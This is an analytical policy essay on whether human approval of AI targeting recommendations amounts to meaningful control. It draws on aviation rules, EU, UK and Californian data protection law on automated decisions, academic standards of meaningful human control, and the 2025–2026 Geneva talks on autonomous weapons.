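EASA published its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, covering Levels 1 and 2, on 10 November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. The second will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not responded to them as of 10 September. The proposals are not yet binding, but they matter because the EU's AI Act applies to civil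 aviation mainly through the industry's own rules, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

For now, EASA would not allow certified systems to keep learning while in operation. Developers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a documented process. Halldale also reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the "sole decision-making authority" and rejects systems whose reasoning nobody can trace. TCAS fits the second demand better than the first, because its logic is open to inspection but a pilot who receives a command has very little left to decide.

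The levels describe the formal division of work, not how well a person performs their part. Both programs in the invented case would be at Level 1, whether the officer had a day to check the building or 20 seconds. EASA recognises this problem and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, which Boeing judged badly in its analysis.

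According to EASA, a tool may also need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without doing so, the tool should be tested in proportion to the risk. The FDA's exemption for medical software follows similar reasoning, but it depends on whether the developer intended to make a review possible, not on whether anyone actually verifies the output.

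### What carries over to targeting

Armed forces could adopt the main lesson of Überlingen without new technology by deciding before an operation which source prevails when two conflict. If live video shows families at a building that the database lists as a command post, the crew should already know that the video suspends the strike, and should not have to decide in the last 30 seconds.

A command to hold fire is the closest equivalent to a TCAS command. Software could issue one when it detects a person inside the danger area, with an exception for cases such as an immediate threat to the crew's own side. Requiring crews to obey is much easier to defend for a command to hold than for a command to strike, because a false hold would usually delay an attack or lose a target, whereas a false strike could kill everyone in a block of flats. It would still be a poor rule if the software ordered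 holds so often that crews learned to ignore them, or if people took the absence of a hold as permission to fire.

The lesson of the 737 MAX also applies to a force that counts an officer's review as a safeguard. The force should test that review with ordinary officers, at the real pace of work and with several problems at once. If it assumes that officers catch nine in ten wrong labels and they catch only one in ten, nine times as many get through as it planned for.

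An error rate is harder to establish in war than in aviation because an enemy has good reason to make a command post look like a clinic, whereas airliners do not disguise themselves to defeat TCAS. Feedback is also slower. A TCAS encounter ends within a minute and leaves records from both aircraft, while the causes of the Minab strike remain undisclosed nine months later. Investigators can still measure how often a program mislabels buildings or underestimates deaths if they have access and time.

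No amount of access would produce an error rate for judgements of excessiveness. Pilots, airlines and passengers agree that a collision is a failure, but two reasonable commanders can know exactly how many civilians died and what the attack achieved and still disagree about whether the deaths were excessive. If a program matched commanders' past decisions in 99 cases out of 100, that figure would measure its agreement with those commanders rather than how often their decisions were right. An order to treat the program's answer as binding would therefore lack the evidence that makes it reasonable to order a pilot to climb.

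## How data protection law tells real human review from nominal review

A TCAS command leaves the pilot little to decide, but an officer who receives a target recommendation still has to make a judgement, and approving the recommendation does not prove that they made one. Banks and employers also point to staff approvals when someone challenges their software. European courts and regulators have had to decide when those approvals reflect real review, because the EU's main rule on automated decisions applies only if no person takes a real part in the decision.

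### Article 22 and the reviewer's authority

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

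A company's decisions are still "solely" automated if it just pays someone to click "approve" on every output, according to guidance that the EU's data protection regulators first adopted in 2017. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The regulators apply much the same test when a person asks for a review after an automated decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, quotes their requirement that this reviewer have "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

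A reviewer needs both authority and competence to pass the regulators' test, and the two do not always go together. In the invented case, the officer has the authority to refuse the strike but cannot check how either program reached its result. An analyst on the staff may know exactly what the casualty program leaves out but have no power to stop the attack.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal would not change what counts as real human involvement. In November 2026 a commentary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, still described Article 22 and its three exceptions as the law in force.

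### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A company that sells decision support software to an army could make the same argument.

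The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected this argument in December 2023. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) divides Article 22 into three conditions, and the court found that the score could meet all of them:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
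2. **It must be based solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** A German court had found that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases".

In the important second step, the court asked whether the scoring was automated, rather than whether the bank's refusal was. It concluded that a score is an automated decision in its own right if it plays a "determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. In that case, it doesn't matter how long a bank employee spent on the file, and the GDPR prohibits the scoring unless one of the three exceptions applies.

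The court also wanted to close a gap in the law that could have left OQ unable to get an explanation of her score, even if she had a right to one. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the score, but it usually would not have the information to do so.

The result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A score might not count as a decision if lenders often departed from it. The CJEU did not set a percentage for "almost all cases".

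### What SCHUFA would imply for a target recommendation

Suppose a program recommends 1,000 buildings as targets and officers approve 980 of them. Under the CJEU's reasoning, the recommendation would probably count as a decision. The armed force could not treat it as mere preparation, and would have to justify how the program selects buildings as well as how officers approve them. The staff who chose the program's settings would then look more like people who "decide upon an attack". Wolf reaches a similar result under Article 57 by applying the duty to verify from the moment a force chooses its classification method.

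The analogy would not give the software company legal duties. SCHUFA had duties because the GDPR binds any organisation that decides how and why to process personal data, whereas Article 57 binds the people who plan or decide on an attack. But the gap that worried the CJEU also exists in targeting. In the Minab case, Palantir said it was not responsible for finding faults in the intelligence, while some staff assumed that its software was checking for them.

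An approval rate of 98 per cent, like a low ResQu score, does not show whether the officers checked anything. A better test is whether they rely heavily on the recommendation, as in the German court's question about a lender that "draws strongly" on a score. Officers who check fresh video of every building do not, because they would reach nearly the same answers without the recommendation, but officers who see only a label and an address have no other information to use.

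### The Uber drivers

The CJEU never had to examine a human reviewer's work, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that those drivers lost significant income as a result.

Uber replied that its staff had reviewed the software's findings, and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before it permanently deactivated an account. The lower court accepted this as human involvement, but the appeal court did not. Turner (2023), a barrister, quotes the appeal court's finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, even though Uber employees had taken part in them.

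The appeal court had evidence of how Uber treated the drivers as well as Uber's description of its own process. According to WageIndicator, Uber had no personal contact with them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the deactivations were final. A driver who took a suspiciously long route might have been avoiding a closed road, and a reviewer could find that out by asking. An officer cannot call the residents of a building before a strike, but can look for evidence that the program did not supply.

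The court also barred Uber from citing trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions. Without that information, the drivers would have had little chance of showing that a review was symbolic.

A much larger case against Uber is less useful here. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts automatically. The original complaint, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, went to the French regulator, CNIL, whose summary, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to the "complete absence of human intervention". The fine covers suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. Uber has appealed and, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, denies that it ever automated permanent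 deactivations.

The Dutch authority found no human review at all, so its decision does not settle how much review would have been enough, but it had addressed that question in draft guidance in March 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), the draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the software and to exercise that authority when the case warrants it. Reviewers who never overrule the software, even when it is plainly wrong, would fail this test. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* similarly describes routine approval of recommendations as unlikely to be sufficient, and predicts that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act will also require substantive review.

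### The British and Californian tests

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether human involvement is meaningful in particular kinds of case. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

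In March the ICO published draft guidance on the test, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It lists what a reviewer should do and be able to do, and the ICO expects organisations to keep a record of the reviewer's involvement. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO planned to issue the final version over the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A statutory code that courts must take into account was still in preparation in November, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), and is not expected to take effect until 2027.

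California's rules themselves contain the test for human involvement. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making in important matters such as jobs and loans, and the National Law Review lists the three things a person must do to count as involved. The California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* records the state's final approval. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part that covers it.

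An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target would do well on some parts of these tests and badly on others.

| | UK draft guidance | California | Officer with 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Depends on training |
| Evidence | Takes the relevant data and factors into account | Reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information | Almost certainly fails |
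| Authority | Can alter the decision | Can make or change the decision based on that analysis | Passes on paper |
| Timing | Acts before the decision takes effect | Not stated separately | Passes |
| Coverage | Considers every decision, not a sample | Not stated separately | Passes if an officer sees every target |

The ICO also rejects the idea that designing or building a system counts as involvement in its later decisions. By that reasoning, a commander who approved the program's settings in January was not involved when it selected a building in March. The ICO does accept that a person has made the decision if the system only applies a rule that the person set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. By analogy, a program that approved every strike with forecast casualties below a cut-off would be making its own decisions, because the forecast requires an evaluation even though people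 set the cut-off.

Calling a product "decision support" does not prove that human review is meaningful either. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO found many employers described their recruitment software this way, though in practice there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO had warned in 2019 that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, 2019). It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system. naviHealth's staff are unlikely to have had that confidence, because they risked discipline for missing the program's forecasts.

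California originally planned to go further. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, including by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency later dropped that part. One objector, in a letter the agency published, had argued that the state's privacy law did not authorise the agency to regulate human decisions just because technology had informed them.

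California's final rule can therefore lead to a different result from SCHUFA. Suppose a bank employee understands the credit score, analyses the rest of the file and has authority to lend anyway, but refuses 98 per cent of applicants with low scores. This is a human decision under California's test, but in the EU the score could still be an automated decision because it determines the result so often.

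An employee who reads every file but always defers to the score might pass California's test, although the refusal rate would reveal the pattern. That rate alone would not show whether anyone had read the files. For targeting, an investigator would therefore need to know both how often officers depart from the software and what else they examined.

### The limits of the comparison

None of these laws governs attacks. The GDPR does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, and the UK has an exemption for defence. California's rules apply to businesses.

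Data protection rules also protect the person a decision is about, so they fit a system like Lavender, which reportedly marked individual men as suspected militants, better than a program that flags buildings. Neither system classifies the neighbours who would die in the strike, and the program that estimates casualties may count them only as a regional average.

A finding that human review was nominal also has different consequences under data protection law and the law of armed conflict. In the UK, a company can usually automate a decision fully if it explains the decision and lets the affected person challenge it with a human reviewer. A driver who loses an account this way can get it back, and perhaps some lost income, but nobody can reverse a strike. The law of armed conflict therefore requires real human judgement before the attack, and a right to human review afterwards cannot replace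 it.

The test for human review in data protection law becomes weaker as the work gets closer to security. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) notes that the police and the intelligence services have separate rules. Under the 2025 Act, the police can sometimes withhold the usual safeguards to protect national security, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an "opportunity" to "accept, reject or influence" it. An officer with 20 seconds and a reject button has that opportunity, so the kind of review that the Amsterdam court called symbolic would probably satisfy the rule for intelligence services.

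## What a standard of meaningful human control would require

The option to reject the software's output is enough under the British rule for intelligence services, but hardly any advocates of meaningful human control would accept that alone. They want the person with that option to understand what they are approving, but disagree about how much that person must know and whether someone else in the headquarters can have that knowledge instead.

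To compare the proposals, suppose the officer has 20 seconds to deal with the four-storey building. The screen shows the label "command post", an address and the forecast of six deaths. The officer has had a day's training on the software and may reject any recommendation. No analyst has looked at the building since the program flagged it.

### Knowing enough to decide

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the weapons debate in 2013 through Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews. In 2016 the group set out four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the technology, the intended result and the surroundings. People should exercise judgement and act in time, and be able to intervene. Someone should also be accountable.

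The officer does not meet the information element, because the screen does not show why the program chose this building. They also fail the judgement element, since nobody can assess a building from an address. They might still meet the fourth element, accountability, because their name is on the approval, but Article 36 does not accept accountability alone as control. It has argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without real awareness of the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense.

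Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a less demanding standard in "Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems" (2015). It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, and to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. It also requires testing and training that make their control effective. Horowitz and Scharre did not want to hold new weapons to a stricter standard than people already accept for old ones. An artillery crew firing at coordinates beyond the horizon may know less about the target than the officer does, but it relies on people who have checked the target.

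The officer fails this test too, but only because nobody has checked the building. If analysts had studied fresh video of it that morning and the officer knew this, 20 seconds could be enough to read their conclusion and make a decision. Without that check, spending ten minutes looking at the same label and address would add almost nothing. A fixed minimum time would therefore be a poor standard.

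### Tracking and tracing

In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for a system made up of people and machines.

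The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One way to test this is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose displaced families move into the building. The program relies on phone signals and old reports, so it keeps the label, and the extra phones may even raise the confidence level it assigns. The officer sees the same label and approves the strike. The families' presence should have changed the decision but did not, so the officer and the software together fail the tracking condition.

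The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others could justifiably hold them responsible. A colonel who had tested the program, knew its error rates and set the pace of approvals could meet the condition even if the officer did not.

Tracking would improve if engineers added live video and the software removed a building from the list when families appeared, even though the officer still had only 20 seconds. In principle, a fully autonomous weapon could satisfy both conditions while a weapon with an inattentive operator failed them. This is an advantage if the aim is to keep attacks responsive to human reasons, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks a person must consider each death.

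Tracking is also harder to test for proportionality judgements than for target labels. Everyone can agree that the label should change if the enemy moves out, but if the forecast rises from six deaths to nine, people must first decide whether three more deaths should change the judgement.

### Control that depends on the weapon

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue in "Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems" (2021) that one level of control cannot suit every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming missiles at sea leaves little time for discussion and endangers few civilians, which is very different from bombing a town. But they want every arrangement to preserve three human roles:

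- A *fail-safe actor* can stop a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack.
- An *accountability attractor* is someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible.
- A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and property.

Amoroso and Tamburrini build on a five-level scale of human control over attacks by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and strictest level, a person finds the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the person has only a limited time to veto the attack, and at the fifth nobody is involved. Amoroso and Tamburrini require the strictest levels by default, and allow exceptions only if states agree on them in a treaty or similar instrument.

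The officer is on the third level, so the approval fails by default. It also fails on the roles. An officer who cannot spot a wrong label cannot act as a fail-safe, and is a weak accountability attractor because they could truthfully say they did not know about the families.

The scale, like EASA's levels for aviation, does not distinguish an officer who has 20 seconds from one who spends a day checking the building. The three roles make that distinction much better.

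Jonathan Kwik, who helped design the formula that divides harm by advantage, offers a more practical version in "A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control" (2022). It has five elements: awareness of the system and the situation, the choice and setting of the weapon ("weaponeering"), control over the context of use, prediction of the effects, and accountability. This version suits a headquarters because different people can supply different elements. For example, staff could choose a smaller bomb, and a commander could prohibit using the program in towns where its labels are unreliable.

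In the 20-second case, the officer has a prediction of six deaths but lacks the awareness needed to judge whether it is sound, and nobody has restricted where the program may be used. The approval therefore does not meet the standard of meaningful human control. A commander can use Kwik's elements to identify what to fix, and would make most of the changes before the 20 seconds begin.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

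The United States avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, instead requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 edition also calls for realistic testing, training, and interfaces that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them.

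The directive sets no minimum for "appropriate". In a 2018 working paper for the talks in Geneva, the United States explained that what is appropriate varies with the weapon, the mission and the setting. It also distinguished control of a weapon from judgement about force, arguing that an operator might control every function of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement if they reflexively approved whatever strikes the system recommended.

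By that explanation, the officer may have exercised almost no judgement, and the directive does not make clear whether so little was appropriate. The directive also covers only weapon systems, so it probably excludes a stand-alone program that flags buildings. If engineers built the same program into a weapon, the weapon could count as semi-autonomous provided an operator still selected the targets. Most semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so a 20-second approval could reduce the scrutiny the weapon receives.

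### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

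The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 is only an analogy here. The casualty program itself might meet the article's standard if it displayed its assumptions and had a reject button. The officer's use of it would still fall short, because nobody can interpret the figure of six or watch for automation bias in 20 seconds with nothing to compare the figure with. The Act partly addresses this by separately requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

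| Standard | Does the 20-second approval pass? | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (the group) | No | Fresh evidence about the building and time to consider it |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | A check by analysts that the officer has reason to trust |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails tracking, may pass tracing | A system that notices when families move in |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | An internationally agreed exception that preserves the three human roles |
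| Kwik | No | Known error rates and limits on where staff use the program |
| Directive 3000.09 | Unclear | A minimum for "appropriate" judgement |
| Article 14, by analogy | The product might, the officer's use would not | More time and a second source of evidence |

### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked on elements for a possible new instrument. The group had to decide by consensus, so any of the 128 member states could block the text.

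The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It treats this as necessary to ensure that lethal autonomous weapons comply with international law, and lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
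- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention
- make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

Some of these measures would help the officer. At 20 seconds each, one person can approve 180 buildings an hour. A limit of ten engagements an hour would allow six minutes for each, which might be enough to look at recent video. Under the draft, states should also test systems realistically, train users, and prevent or reduce automation bias as far as possible.

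But the verb was usually "should", and the testing and training measures came "in addition to their legal obligations". In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked for those words to be removed so that the measures could become binding. The word "meaningful" did not appear. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), a side event during the final session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

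### Four terms that disappeared

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft final report that was stronger in one respect. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. A speaker from the University of Nottingham later suggested definitions of these terms. *Predictability* would mean being able to anticipate the system's behaviour under foreseeable conditions, and *reliability* would mean the probability that it functions correctly. *Traceability* would mean recording and reconstructing its inputs, outputs and behaviour, and *explainability* would mean being able to understand them.

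The officer in the 20-second case lacks all four. They cannot predict when the program will mislabel a clinic, do not know how often it does, and cannot find out which phone signals led to the label or why those signals mattered.

The July draft was also weaker in that it no longer limited the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted that limit back. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the strike. Unlike a tank, a block of flats with a command post on one floor can also return to civilian use overnight.

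A revised draft followed on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. It dropped "explainable" and kept the other three terms. According to an automatic transcript of that morning's session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair said he had tried to clarify what the four terms required because some delegations did not regard them as agreed concepts in the law of armed conflict.

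Other changes to the draft affected the human role. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, the Nottingham speaker noted that the draft no longer included the word "human" before "control". Sri Lanka objected to the addition of "as feasible" to the paragraph on exercising human judgement. Its delegate feared that a force in intense fighting could claim that monitoring an algorithm was not feasible, which would turn a legal duty into an operational preference. The 20-second approval shows why this matters, since with that wording a headquarters that chooses to strike hundreds of targets a day can say it has no time to check them.

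### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report overnight, when it was already Saturday in Geneva, but the official date was Friday 4 September because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock". Human Rights Watch reported that the final version had lost all four terms, along with its references to design, development and ethical considerations. It named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on weakening the report. Human Rights Watch still thought the report a sufficient basis for negotiations, because it describes the weapons, restricts those that cannot comply with the law, and affirms that human control and judgement are necessary.

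The description of an autonomous weapon is broader than it might have been. In a United Nations transcript from the last evening, the chair recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, so it applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. The description still covers a weapon that receives only a category of targets and finds the individual objects itself.

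The chair later told a preparatory meeting for the November conference that the report contains a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict. Türkiye used the same word order. With this wording, "human" clearly qualifies judgement but perhaps not control, so a state could argue that automatic limits on a weapon are sufficient control. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked the group to attach "human" to both words.

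Türkiye also qualified its agreement just before the adoption. Its delegate stated that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict). Türkiye did not read them as requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that "must" in the report reflected only the obligations each state already had, which matters because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I.

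Türkiye's reading does not bind other states, but it is hard to refute. The report is not a treaty, and the group could adopt it only because states with very different aims all accepted the wording. An officer's lawyer could cite the report as evidence of what states consider good practice, but would still have to find the duty itself in Article 57 or customary law.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and that Washington sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. Washington's position is consistent with the word "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09.

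Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law. But its delegate argued that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. If each state chose its own methods, a state could decide that its 20-second approvals were adequate control.

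The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. It asked for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature, and for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Austria was also disappointed, and its delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

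### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. According to Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots had reported that 70 of the 128 member states favoured negotiating a binding instrument, but the consensus rule meant a majority was not enough. The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to keep working for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

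The new mandate lets a group of experts elaborate an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so participants chose "develop" (as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* translates it). Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

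Negotiators could restore the four terms or remove more of the text over the next two years. Either way, their mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, and most of the software in the invented case does not fall into that category.

### Why the officer's software falls outside

The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The building-finding program identifies a target and arguably selects it, but an officer then approves the strike and a crew in a separate aircraft releases the bomb. Because the program cannot engage a target, it does not fit the description. The casualty program fits even less, because it does not identify targets.

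The chair's reading narrows this gap for some weapons. An armed drone that normally needs an officer's approval to strike, but has a setting that lets it attack by itself, is capable of engaging a target without intervention. It should therefore count as an autonomous weapon even while an officer approves every strike. If the manufacturer permanently removed that setting, the drone would fall outside the text, although the officer would still see the same screen for the same 20 seconds.

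No such reading would cover Maven at Minab, or Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, because in both cases people kept the final approval and separate weapons carried out the strikes. The ICRC's proposal would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, so they could not attack the four-storey building, a block of flats that became a military objective only through its use. Decision support software could still recommend attacking it, which is odd because an out-of-date classification is just as dangerous when software only recommends the target.

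### Whether the rules should cover decision support

The main argument for covering decision support is based on how people respond to it. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, random advice reduced the accuracy of people's final choices to chance. A rule that applies only when nobody approves the strike assumes that approval works as a safeguard. It also gives armed forces a reason to keep a nominal approver, because having one exempts the system from the rule and provides someone to blame.

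Most of the measures in the December draft would also transfer easily. A headquarters can limit how many recommendations each officer receives, test the software in realistic conditions, and stop a supplier from changing the target profile without review. A deactivation mechanism would matter less, because a recommendation does no harm unless someone acts on it.

Opponents can reply that the law already covers the officer. Article 57 requires people to verify targets and judge proportionality whatever software they use, and adopting a new instrument might imply that these duties were previously in doubt. That is a good reason to draft new rules carefully, but an argument against having any would also rule out new rules for autonomous weapons. The law of armed conflict already applies to those weapons, and Russia cites this to oppose new restrictions on them. States that want such rules evidently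 think that general duties need more detail when machines do part of the work.

A better objection is that the requirements could cover too much. Decision support could include a weather forecast, a digital map or the spreadsheet an analyst uses to calculate casualties. If each of these needed special testing and a human-control procedure, staff would face a lot of paperwork for little benefit to civilians. They might also avoid software that helps them find a safer weapon or a safer time of day. Any extension would have to be narrow, for example covering only software that proposes a specific target or forecasts the civilian harm from a specific attack. That definition would cover both programs in the invented case, the first because it proposes targets and the second because it forecasts harm, but not the map or the weather forecast.

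The political objection is also serious, because adding decision support to the talks now could undo what consensus they have. After more than ten years, states have a non-binding text on weapons that most of them agree are a problem, and to get it they had to drop the word "explainable", among other things. The United States already uses decision support in its operations and would have to agree to limits on it. The convention is also about weapons, and some governments do not accept that targeting software is a weapon.

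A separate agreement would avoid that risk. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, already covers decision support. States that endorse it commit to training people to understand the limits of these systems and to reducing the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not binding and has no test for whether an approval was real, but it shows that governments can discuss this software without first agreeing to call it a weapon.

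On balance, targeting software should have its own rules, with the narrow scope described above, but the Geneva talks are probably the wrong place to write all of them. The experts there could still close the worst part of the gap by defining "intervention by a human operator". They could define it to require that the person had evidence beyond the recommendation, enough time to consider it and real authority to refuse. The Amsterdam court took a similar approach when it did not count Uber's symbolic reviews as human involvement.

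Under that definition, an integrated weapon whose operator approves each target in 20 seconds from a label and an address would count as autonomous, even if it could not fire without the approval. The strike on the four-storey building would need the separate rules, because the software and the aircraft are not one system. Those rules could use the same three conditions. The officer has the authority to refuse the strike but lacks the time and the evidence, so the approval would not meet them. It could meet them if analysts had checked that morning's video and sent it with their findings, and the officer had ten minutes to consider both.

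## What records the standard would require

A headquarters that wants to show it met the standard has to keep more than an approval with a name and a time on it. Suppose two officers have the same fresh video, the same ten minutes and the same authority to refuse a strike on the four-storey building. If one studies the video and weighs the likely deaths before approving, while the other answers an email and then presses "approve", both leave the same kind of approval behind.

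### Four things to prove

A reviewer would need evidence that the officer knew enough, had time, could refuse and made the judgement.

To provide evidence of knowledge, the record must first identify the version of each program, because retraining may change a program's answers and a test of the new version would not show what the old one did. The record must also include the inputs, the date of the observation behind each one, and the output with its uncertainty. A copy of the screen is needed too, since a database may have held the full range of possible deaths while the officer saw only the number six. Assaad and Dorsey want engineers to plan for auditability from the design stage. Their advice is practical as well as legal, because nobody can later recover a result that the program never stored.

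The software can automatically log when the officer opened the file, how long each item stayed on the screen and when the officer made the decision. If a three-minute video was open for 15 seconds, the log would show that the officer did not watch all of it.

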